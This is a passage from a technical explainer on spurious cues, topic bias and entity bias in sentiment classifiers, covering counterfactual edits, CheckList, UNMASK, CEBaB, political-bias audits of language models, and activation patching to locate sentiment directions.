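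Ordinary test data had not revealed these faults. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, probably because most of them have other words that indicate the right label. A Microsoft team that had already tested its service extensively spent five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2.

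The failure rates are for systems from 2019 and 2020, but the method works on any model that returns labels. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) applied it to a RoBERTa model that detects biased wording in news. The model recognised 82% of biased statements and 92% of unbiased ones, but its accuracy fell to 48% on neutral sentences that quoted someone else's biased statement. This test resembles the one in the last row of the table, where the model has to separate the writer's opinion from other people's.

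### Reviews rewritten by people

Templates produce simple sentences, whereas real reviews mix opinions with plot summaries and asides. So for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid online workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,440 IMDB reviews while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker added "predictable" to a description of a landscape, and another put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. Another changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", treating the written rating as genuine evidence of sentiment.

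There was rarely one obvious way to reverse a review's sentiment. Two workers edited each review, and on average both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest. A single revised review therefore tests only some of the evidence in the original.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, on the 1,707 revised versions of those reviews, or on both. The results below are accuracies in per cent. The support vector machine is another classifier based on word counts.

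| Classifier and training data | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, original | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Support vector machine, revised | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Support vector machine, both | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| BERT, original | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT, revised | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| BERT, both | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The word-count classifier did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. A revised review keeps most of its original words, so a classifier that spreads its weights over the whole text tends to repeat its old label. The word-count classifier's strongest cues included "romantic" for positive and "horror" for negative, which the workers had no reason to change. Combining the original and revised reviews made each of these words about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so they no longer predicted the label. BERT's accuracy fell by only five points,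 perhaps because of its earlier training on other text.

In another experiment, classifiers were trained on only the text that the workers had left unedited. This text should fit either sentiment, yet a support vector machine trained on it was 57.8% accurate on ordinary test reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Correlations such as those with genre may explain this, but the workers may also have left some genuine evidence in place, as Joshi and He's analysis would predict. BERT scored 49.2% in the same experiment, so it learned nothing useful from the unedited text.

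The revisions also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to sentiment. A BERT model trained to tell the two apart was correct 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of a classifier's errors on revised reviews may therefore come from the workers' writing style.

### The smallest edit that changes the model's label

Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit a review until a person would label it differently. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) introduced an automatic method that edits a text until the classifier labels it differently. A language model rewrites parts of the text, and the method searches for the smallest rewrite that changes the classifier's label.

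Edits can reveal an unsuspected cue. Some of MiCE's edits to IMDB reviews changed little more than a numeric rating, such as from 7/10 to 4/10, which exposed the same reliance on ratings that Bastings and colleagues mention.

A minimal edit shows one way to change the label, but other edits of similar size may work as well. Minimal edits are therefore most useful for suggesting hypotheses. If several of them change a rating, for example, a developer can test whether the classifier relies on ratings by changing only the rating in many other reviews and measuring Δ*p*.

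### UNMASK: from proposed cues to tested ones

A developer using MiCE has to read the edits and notice a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate the whole process in UNMASK, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs it if necessary.
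2. A program runs these rules on 5,000 training texts. It keeps a rule only if the pattern and a label occur together more often than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests, and only if the result holds on texts set aside for this purpose. It then removes near-duplicates and selects up to ten rules.
3. The program drops rules that fail the quick screen for reliance described earlier, which uses texts whose right label contradicts the pattern.
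4. GPT-4o edits texts so that the rule returns false but the right label stays the same. The program checks the first condition, and Qwen3-32B checks the second by labelling the edited text without seeing the intended label.
5. The program averages Δ*p* over all pairs of original and edited texts. It confirms reliance if the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points and a paired t-test rules out chance at the 1% level.

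The paper's printed formula subtracts the edited text's probability from itself, evidently a misprint for the edited text's probability minus the original's. Comparing each text with its own edited version cancels out the large differences in how confidently a model labels different texts.

The main test used MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. GPT-4o proposed 625 cues, and ten passed the statistical filter. One was that the two sentences shared more than two words, which predicts that the second follows from the first. Removing this overlap lowered the probability of that label by an average of 15.0 points. UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and it confirmed the same cues with all three seeds.

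The rule with the strongest correlation in the data looked for words such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, and it failed for both models. But that test had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so BERT may still rely on this cue.

The size of the confirmed effects is also uncertain. When a text matched several rules, GPT-4o removed all the patterns together, so the 15 points may include the effects of related cues. Some edits changed the meaning slightly. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had not clearly kept the right label. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, a perfectly accurate model's score could fall by up to ten points even if the model did not rely on the cue.

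However, changes in meaning cannot explain all the results. For three cues, the edits lowered BERT's probabilities by about 7 to 10 points but hardly changed RoBERTa's. Both models received the same edited texts, so a change in meaning should have affected both.

### Why no sentiment cue passed

UNMASK found ten rules that predicted the label well on SST-2 and ten on IMDB. Five of the SST-2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules had enough matching texts to test BERT, and none of these rules passed. The edits lowered the probability of the associated label by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava trained only one model per dataset, with a single seed.

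They had expected this result, because sentiment words express what the label records. They also take it as evidence that BERT has learned to ignore these correlations, which doesn't follow. Nearly all the rules were lists of opinion words. One IMDB rule matched "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and one SST-2 rule matched "worst", "cheap" or "lazy". An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to express that praise in another way, and it leaves the rest of the praise in place. A model can therefore rely on all of these words and still give nearly the same output after the edit.

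The word-count model makes this easy to check. Suppose a long review contains five words of praise, each with a weight of +1, and every other word has a weight of zero. The score is +5 and the probability of a positive label is 0.993. Deleting one of the five words lowers the score to +4 and the probability to 0.982. The model relies only on these five words, yet the probability falls by 1.1 percentage points, well below UNMASK's threshold of three. Tracking the score instead would have shown that each word supplied a fifth of the evidence.

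The search was also unlikely to find the cues that have caused the most concern in sentiment classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rules cannot express topic or style. A rule could contain an actor's name, but GPT-4o was instructed to find patterns that recur within a batch, and few names occur several times in 40 reviews. The human check of the edits covered only the inference and toxicity tasks, so nobody has established how well the sentiment edits preserved the label.

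Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, did find questionable cues with a different kind of edit, which kept a phrase and replaced everything around it. They took frequent phrases that were associated with a model's predictions and inserted each one into other contexts from the training data that the model rated about equally likely to be positive or negative. They recorded a rule if the average probability of the associated label across these new texts exceeded 0.7.

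For BERT models, this produced 17 rules on SST-2 and 154 on a set of full film reviews. Many of the SST-2 rules were reasonable, but one linked "in its" to a positive label. On the full reviews, "this film" and "because he's" pointed to a negative label, but for a related encoder trained on SST-2, "this film" pointed to a positive label.

These edits are much less natural than UNMASK's. One of the resulting texts begins "with rare birds in its with the shipping news before it", and a model's output on such a garbled sentence may not reflect how it treats ordinary ones. The neutral contexts also give a phrase the best possible chance of changing the label, whereas UNMASK removed words from reviews that contained plenty of other evidence. The two results are therefore compatible, because "in its" could influence BERT's label for an ambivalent sentence but make no difference to its label for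 a clear one.

### Brittleness

A model is brittle if its label changes under edits that should not matter. If *f* is the classifier and each of *n* texts *x<sub>i</sub>* has one such edited version *x<sub>i</sub>′*, a simple measure of brittleness is the share of labels that change:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each changed label and zero otherwise.

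Reliance on a spurious cue can make a model brittle, but so can other faults. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, swapping two adjacent letters made the five systems fail on 3.8% to 10.4% of tweets. A typo such as "thakns" can hide a genuine cue. Adding random web addresses or usernames made Amazon's service fail on 24.8% of tweets. A model may also rely on the name "Vance" without being brittle to name changes. For example, if replacing the name in a glowing review lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.99 to 0.95, the label stays the same.

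Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether a program gives consistent outputs for related inputs. CheckList's invariance tests are an example. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) examined whether importance scores can help choose which words to edit. They fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BART-large and two versions of a small Qwen model on SST-2, news topics and software issue reports.

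For each text that a model had labelled correctly, Chen and Besenk masked one word at a time to find the word that mattered most. A language model then removed this word or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". In other tests, it inserted a misleading word. They compared these rewrites with simpler edits that deleted the word or inserted words mechanically.

They counted a changed label as a verified failure only if the edited text passed two automatic checks. A language-inference model had to classify each version as following from the other, and the edit could not make the text much less fluent. Deleting the most important word changed DistilBERT's label in 17.57% of the SST-2 tests, but about nine in ten of these changes did not pass the checks, leaving verified failures in only 1.71% of the tests.

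Chen and Besenk found that rewriting by a language model produced verified failures in 3.70% of tests across all models and datasets, 2.30 times the average of 1.61% for the three simpler types of edit. Most of the gain came from the rewriting and little from the explanations. When the language model removed or weakened a randomly chosen word, the failure rate was 3.91%, and choosing the word by importance raised it to 4.63%. For inserted words, the rate was 2.67% with random choice and 2.76% with choice by importance, a difference that chance could explain.

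Even a verified failure may not be a mistake. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model that changes its label in response has arguably understood the sentence. Human annotators found that 94.7% of the texts accepted by the meaning check kept the right label. A perfect classifier would change its label on the other 5% or so. On SST-2, guided rewriting that removed or weakened a word produced verified failures in only 1.8% to 2.8% of tests, so many of those failures could be correct answers.

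The failures in the other two datasets include clearer faults. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. Some models depended on the word "bug" to recognise a bug report, even when the rest of the text plainly described an error. Nouns and names made up nearly half of the words involved in the 2,320 verified failures that Chen and Besenk analysed.

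### Labels that survive too much editing

The opposite fault is a label that stays the same after an edit removes most of the evidence. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) looks for this fault with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

Deleting every zero-weight word from the Vance review doesn't change the word-count model's score. Next, deleting "fell", "but", "Vance" and "asleep", in order of increasing absolute weight, changes the score from +0.3 to +0.6, +1.0, +0.4 and finally +1.9, leaving only "superb". The label stays positive throughout, and its probability rises from 0.57 to 0.87 although the complaint is gone.

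Feng and colleagues found that neural models kept their predictions on reduced texts, while people became less accurate. The results were similar on several tasks, including sentiment classification of IMDB reviews. They attribute this to models being overconfident and too sensitive to small changes in the input. As a partial remedy, they fine-tuned models to give uncertain outputs on reduced texts. A reduced text is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's confidence on it does not show that the model would mislabel an ordinary review.

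The words that remain after input reduction can also give a misleading explanation of the original label. In the Vance example, replacing "Vance" alone in the full review changes the label to negative. Yet input reduction ends with "superb", which wrongly suggests that the name did not matter. This happens because it removes two of the complaint's words before it removes "Vance".

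## Bias from the topic of a text

Topic bias is a shift in predicted sentiment caused by the subject of a text. For example, a classifier may rate food reviews as more positive whatever the reviewer thought of the meal. Replacing "Vance" with another surname tests whether a classifier relies on that name, but topic bias is harder to find because many different words can express the same subject.

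*Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this bias with a few reviews. In the training data, reviews that praise burgers and salsa are positive, and reviews that don't mention food are negative. The model then gives a positive label to a review that begins "The Thai steak is overdressed and underwhelming". "Salsa", "burger" and "Thai steak" are all foods, but the terms have no tokens in common.

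If "steak" never occurred in training, a word-count model has no weight for it, so the word cannot cause this mistake. It can cause the mistake in an encoder, because an encoder starts fine-tuning with similar vectors for words with similar uses. If fine-tuning raises the score for whatever "burger" and "salsa" have in common, the score for "steak" rises too. Zhou and colleagues looked at the vectors that a fine-tuned DistilBERT had for the words most closely associated with size, colour and style in shoe reviews, and found that the words for each topic mostly clustered together.

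### Why highlighted words miss a topic

Importance scores are poorly suited to finding topic bias. The steak review also mentions a "french dip", so the text is still about food after "steak" is removed. Leave-one-out can therefore miss the topic, just as it missed "Vance" next to "superb". Shapley values would divide the credit among all the food words, so each word would get only a small score.

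Comparing word scores across many reviews doesn't help much in detecting a topic bias, because reviews on the same topic may use different words, such as "noodles" in one and "wine list" in another. A developer could add up the scores of all food words, but would first have to suspect that food affects the classifier's output.

### A measure for topic bias

Zhou and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy on texts with and without a concept, separately for each correct label. For label *i*, let

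$$\Delta_i = \text{accuracy on texts with the concept} - \text{accuracy on texts without it}$$

where both accuracies cover only texts whose correct label is *i*. With two labels, the measure is

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}$$

A model that favours texts about music should do better on positive music reviews and worse on negative ones, which gives a positive value. A model that finds all music reviews equally hard loses the same accuracy on both labels and scores zero. These invented figures show the calculation:

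| Correct label | Accuracy with music | Accuracy without music | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96% | 92% | +4 |
| Negative | 84% | 92% | −8 |
| Average of the two | 90% | 92% | −2 |

Bias@C is 4 − (−8) = 12 points, but accuracy averaged over the two labels falls by only 2 points because the 4-point gain on positive reviews offsets half of the 8-point loss on negative ones. Someone who checked only average accuracy on music reviews would see little wrong.

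With more than two labels, the measure averages Δ<sub>*i*</sub> − Δ<sub>*j*</sub> over all pairs in which *i* is the more positive label. On a five-step scale, this gives the two extreme labels the most weight and the middle label none, so it can miss a bias that only affects lukewarm reviews.

### What Zhou and colleagues found

The study used reviews of shoes from Amazon, films from IMDB, businesses from Yelp and restaurants from the CEBaB dataset, plus a set of yes/no questions. GPT-3.5 labeled which concepts each text mentioned, except in CEBaB, which already had human labels. As a check, GPT-3.5 also labeled the "service" concept in CEBaB, and its labels matched the human ones 90.4% of the time.

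They fine-tuned DistilBERT twice for each concept, once on the original training set and once on a modified one. In the modified set, they kept only the texts with one sentiment label among those that mentioned the concept, such as the positive reviews that mentioned food. The table shows Bias@C after each fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Reviews | Concept | Original training set | One-sided training set |
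|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon shoes | Size (only negative kept) | 2.11 | −3.77 |
| | Colour | 1.38 | 14.99 |
| | Style | 11.56 | 13.74 |
| IMDB | Acting | 3.70 | 8.69 |
| | Comedy | 2.51 | 5.14 |
| | Music | 12.07 | 8.25 |
| Yelp | Food | 3.42 | 3.93 |
| | Service (only negative kept) | 2.44 | −3.85 |
| | Price | −0.32 | 5.62 |
| CEBaB | Food | −0.71 | 14.94 |
| | Service | −0.34 | 13.06 |
| | Ambiance | −0.90 | 7.02 |

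The bias of 12.07 for music is the largest from an unaltered dataset. Accuracy on label-balanced test reviews was 88.93% for those that mentioned music and 91.55% for those that didn't. Together, these figures imply that mentioning music raised accuracy on positive reviews by about 3 points and lowered it on negative ones by about 9, much as in the invented example.

One-sided training increased the bias for 11 of the 12 concepts, and the average absolute bias rose from 3.5 to 8.6 points. The exception, music, may be due to noise, because the measure depends on small groups of texts. If the test set had 200 negative music reviews, for example, the margin of error on that group's accuracy alone would be about five points either way.

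A language model can also pick up a topic bias from the examples in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled reviews, four with a given concept, such as shoe style, and four without it. Balanced prompts had both labels in each group, while biased prompts had one label for all the reviews with the concept and the other label for the rest. The average size of the bias on the sentiment datasets was 3.6 points with balanced prompts and 4.4 with biased ones, so most of it was present even when the examples were balanced. For shoe style, the bias was 11.58 points with balanced prompts.

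### Repairing the training data

Zhou and colleagues tried three repairs:

- Downsampling removes texts about the topic until its labels are balanced.
- Adding generated examples balances the labels without losing data. ChatGPT takes a review with the scarcer label and inserts the topic without changing the sentiment.
- Masking hides the ten words most closely associated with the topic.

The averages below use absolute values of the bias and cover eight concepts for DistilBERT and ten for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

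| Training data | DistilBERT, average | DistilBERT, music | Llama 2, average | Llama 2, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 12.07 | 4.19 | 5.35 |
| Downsampled | 3.43 | 7.71 | 3.91 | 8.56 |
| Generated examples added | 2.74 | 4.05 | 2.90 | 8.01 |
| Ten words masked | 4.41 | 8.28 | 2.98 | 2.68 |

For DistilBERT, generated examples reduced the bias most and raised average accuracy on texts about the topic from 79.24% to 80.38%. Masking did little to reduce the bias, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that it does not come from just a few words. But their masking test was weak because they chose words by how much more often they occur with the topic than chance would predict, which favours rare words. The list for colour includes "champagne" and "taupe", and hiding those leaves most mentions of colour in place.

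The results for Llama 2 are less clear than the claim of "similar patterns" suggests. On average, masking worked about as well as adding examples, and for music both kinds of rebalancing made the bias worse.

### Biased models or harder texts?

Bias@C compares different texts, so it cannot by itself show that the topic caused the errors. Negative reviews of musicals may be harder to classify because their writers often praise the songs before complaining about the plot. In that case, a model that ignored the topic would still mislabel more of them and get a positive Bias@C score. The steak review could also mislead such a model, because it calls the french dip "delicious".

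The words associated with a concept can express opinions. In the shoe reviews, the words most associated with style include "stylish" and "comfort", which are usually praise. Some of the 11.56 points for style may therefore come from DistilBERT responding to real praise in reviews that are negative overall.

The comparison between training sets is stronger evidence. The CEBaB test reviews were the same for both models, so their difficulty can't explain why the bias for food went from −0.71 to 14.94. Selective training data can clearly produce topic bias, but it is uncertain how much of the 12.07 for music is topic bias.

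Settling this requires two versions of the same review that differ only in topic. The generated examples come close, but Zhou and colleagues used them for training, not for measuring reliance on topic. The examples would also need checking. In one, ChatGPT added food to a negative review of a zoo by mentioning "a small cafe with limited choices", which kept the review negative but added another complaint.

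### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset of such pairs, although the edits change an opinion rather than a topic. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed (food, service, ambiance or noise). Each aspect could be positive, negative or absent. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled the aspects of each text and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority of labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

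Abraham and colleagues measure the causal effect of each edit in the same way as Δ*p* for a changed name, but for every label at once, and average it over many pairs. The same calculation with the human ratings shows how much the edit should matter. For changes from negative to positive, the average effects in stars were:

| Aspect | Human ratings | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
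| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and BERT puts the aspects in the right order. But service and ambiance affected its predictions about 40% more strongly than they affected people's ratings. This fault is subtler than reliance on a spurious cue, because a rude waiter is a real reason for a lower rating and the model only gives it too much weight.

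These effects do not measure topic bias directly. A direct test would edit texts to add a neutral mention of the food, such as "we ordered the lobster", without changing any of the opinions.

### Concept activation vectors

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB mainly to test methods that estimate the effect of a concept without edited texts. One of the best known, TCAV, uses concept activation vectors. It works in three steps:

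1. Run texts with and without the concept through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction it finds, *v<sub>C</sub>*, is the concept activation vector.
3. For the text to be explained, calculate how quickly the score of label *k* changes as the activations move in that direction:

$$\text{TCAV}_k(x) = \nabla f_k(\phi(x)) \cdot v_C$$

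where φ(*x*) stands for the activations and *f<sub>k</sub>* for the score that the model computes from them for label *k*. Since the user chooses the example texts, the vector can represent a topic that no single word expresses. (Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, look for directions without being given a concept.)

The topic direction can also include anything correlated with the topic. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, one for sentiment (+1 or −1) and one for music (1 or 0), and the model's score is three times the first number, so music has no effect on the score. If 80% of the music examples are positive and the other examples are evenly split, the average sentiment is 0.6 for the music group and 0 for the rest. A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the other group's average from the music group's, which gives (0.6, 1). Moving along this direction changes the score by 3 ×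 0.6 = 1.8, which falsely suggests topic bias. If the music examples were also evenly split, the direction would be (0, 1) and the score would not change.

Abraham and colleagues measured the distance between each method's estimate and the actual effect of the edit in three ways, comparing the direction of the effects, their size, or both. None of the methods clearly beat a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired aspect labels and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for that one. A method that removes a concept's directions from the activations tied with the baseline when only the direction of the effects was compared. TCAV was at a disadvantage because it received no information about whether the edit improved, worsened or removed the review's opinion of the food.

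### Later concept benchmarks

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) beat that baseline on CEBaB both by having a language model write the edited review and by training a model to find better matches among real reviews.

The advantage of edits by language models did not hold on a newer benchmark. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out that CEBaB has short texts, only four concepts, and edits that reflect how people think a review would change. They instead wrote a set of cause-and-effect rules for each of three artificial tasks: screening CVs, detecting diseases and predicting violence against nurses. GPT-4o turned the resulting facts into texts of about 300 words. To create an edited version, a program changed one concept, computed what else had to change under the rules, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the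 same writer profile and outline.

Their first measure is the error in the estimated effect, where 0 is perfect. The second is how often a method correctly orders two effects, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Averages over five models and three tasks were:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
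| Match using a general text-similarity model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match using an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors. But the two benchmarks also measure different things. Under the rules for CVs, gender affects an applicant's education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too. A classifier that used only education would then show an effect of gender. This effect correctly reflects the total influence of gender, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the mention of gender. An edit that leaves the other facts alone is the better test for topic bias.

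Researchers also use CEBaB to create topic bias on purpose. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had one of the two highest ratings and all other reviews had one of the three lowest. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue by training with an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher and testing without it. Instructions that named the wrong concept worked much worse, so the method depends on knowing the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same cue, with 4,279 test reviews that contradict it.

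### Politicians, countries and companies

A text can also be about a person or country, and people's opinions of that subject can affect the predicted sentiment. Names are easier to replace than topics, so researchers can keep the rest of the sentence the same. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked large language models to classify each sentence as positive, negative or neutral towards the named person. They chose sentences in which a new name would not create a false statement or a grammatical error, and wrote a male and a female version of each.

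If the sentence determines the answer, every name should get the same label. For each sentence *s*, they measured the disagreement as entropy:

$$H_s = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of names that get label *k*. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) If all names get the same label, the entropy is zero. If 90% get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is 0.47. The average over sentences was above zero for all 42 combinations of seven models and six languages.

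On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and stronger in the larger Qwen and Llama models than in the smaller ones.

As a control, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, which suggests that it came from what the models had learned about the politicians. The models still rated women's names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower. The invented names also made the labels slightly more accurate in most cases, so developers can use this replacement as a partial fix.

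Such a bias can come from the labelled texts used to train a classifier. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) examined their own Polish model, which rates texts from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Politicians' names alone scored between 42.3 and 56.6, and party and gender explained about two-thirds of the variation. After the researchers retrained the model without texts that mentioned these politicians, party and gender explained 42%. The analysis covered only 22 politicians, two of them women. Some related texts stayed in the training data, including tweets about Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of the most mentioned politician. The result doesn't show whether the annotators' politics caused the bias, as Plisiecki and colleagues suspect, or whether the tweets about some parties were more negative.

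*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a much larger follow-up, covered politicians, countries and 1,200 companies. The tasks included classifying sentiment, judging financial risk and judging breaches of international law. For each task, GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences, each meant to have the same correct answer whatever name it contained. For politicians, parties, companies and news sources, biases measured with these artificial sentences correlated strongly with those measured on real texts.

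The political pattern appeared again across 16 models with downloadable weights, including some from the Qwen3 family. Western countries and companies also scored higher than those from the Global South. Larger models again showed more bias, while models trained to follow instructions showed less than their base versions. Asking in Russian or Chinese did not raise Russia's or China's scores. The study did not test closed models such as GPT or Gemini.

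The size of these biases is hard to interpret. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the average score over all names and divided by the standard deviation:

$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If a model gives nearly every name the same score, σ is small and a trivial difference can produce a large δ. Sweden's average of +0.62 and North Korea's of −1.26 therefore show which country the models favour, but not how often the name would change a label. The averages also combine four tasks, and a bias can reverse between them. Israel scored +0.149 on average in three of the tasks and −0.427 in the one about international law. A developer checking a sentiment classifier for bias therefore has to test it on sentiment.

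## Sentiment and spurious cues inside the model

Testing a classifier with different names shows how much a name affects the label, but not which parts of the network respond to it. Researchers look for those parts by changing activations while the model runs. A developer who finds these parts may be able to switch them off or recognise other names that have the same effect.

### Activation patching

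Activation patching copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure that would work as follows for the Vance review:

1. Write a copy of the review with a neutral name that has the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart.
2. Run the model on the original review and save its activations.
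3. Run it on the copy, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved values.
4. Measure how far the logit difference moves towards its value for the original review.
5. Repeat this for other components and positions.

Suppose the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit is +0.5 with "Vance" and −0.5 with the neutral name. If copying one head's output from the "Vance" run into the neutral-name run raises the difference from −0.5 to +0.2, that head can produce 70% of the name's effect by itself.

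This tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the effect. To test whether it is necessary, researchers copy its activations from the neutral run into the Vance run and see whether the effect disappears. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can pass on the effect of the name, replacing one of them in the Vance run changes nothing, because the other still works, but copying either one into the neutral run produces the effect. If the effect requires both heads, copying one into the neutral run does nothing, but replacing either one in the Vance run removes the effect.

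Ablation needs only one text. It replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, which disrupts everything the component carries. Patching changes only what differs between the two texts. Both methods can underestimate a component's contribution, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

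Changing a head normally affects everything that comes after it. A variant called path patching lets the change reach only one later component. This separates a head's direct effect on the label from its effect through other heads.

### Finding a sentiment direction

Patching can also target a single direction in the residual stream instead of a whole component. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction along which positive texts lie at one end and negative texts at the other. They used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models that are now old, and template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." Three of their methods were:

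- The difference of means subtracts the average activations at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones.
- A linear probe is a logistic regression that separates the two groups, and it gives a direction in the same way as a concept activation vector.
- Learned patching, which they call distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

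Let *d* be the direction, rescaled to length one, *h* the activations at a position and *h′* those from the other text. Patching and ablation along the direction are then

$$\text{patching: } h \leftarrow h + \big[(h'-h)\cdot d\big]\,d \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

Everything at right angles to *d* stays the same.

A small example shows why the methods can give different results. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, sentiment and enthusiasm, each +1 or −1, and the model's answer depends only on sentiment. In the template reviews the two numbers are always equal, so the difference of means gives them equal weight. Patching along that direction works on the templates, where it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1). But if the negative review is enthusiastic, (−1, 1), and the positive one is restrained, (1, −1), the differences in sentiment and enthusiasm cancel along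 that direction and the patch changes nothing.

Learned patching gives sentiment more weight because only sentiment changes the answer. Training on the same templates would yield a direction of about (0.92, 0.38), and patching along it would move the sentiment of the enthusiastic negative review from −1 to 0. On the templates, the patch overshoots, turning (−1, −1) into (1.41, 0), a combination that no real text produces. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that learned patching may overfit and push activations outside their normal range.

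They tested the directions on Pythia-1.4b with phrases from the Stanford treebank. They removed the 17% of phrases that the model misclassified, then paired phrases of equal length and opposite sentiment, which gave 460 pairs. The table shows how often patching the best single layer for each method reversed the model's preferred answer.

| Direction | Template reviews | Treebank pairs |
|---|---|---|
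| Learned patching | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All three methods found directions that affect the model's answers, since a random direction had almost no effect. But the simpler directions lost most of their effect on real reviews, and even the best one failed on nearly half of the pairs. The directions transferred best to real reviews in layers near the middle of the network, which suggests that they reflect more than the sentiment of individual words.

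For ablation, Tigges and colleagues tested the larger Pythia-2.8b on treebank reviews that it classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Removing the learned direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

### Sentiment stored at commas

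Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction only at commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance and almost half of the loss from removing the direction everywhere. Commas play a smaller role when measured by logit difference, which fell by 18% with removal at commas and by 71% with removal everywhere. The two measures can differ because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, and losing a little evidence can change the label of a borderline review.

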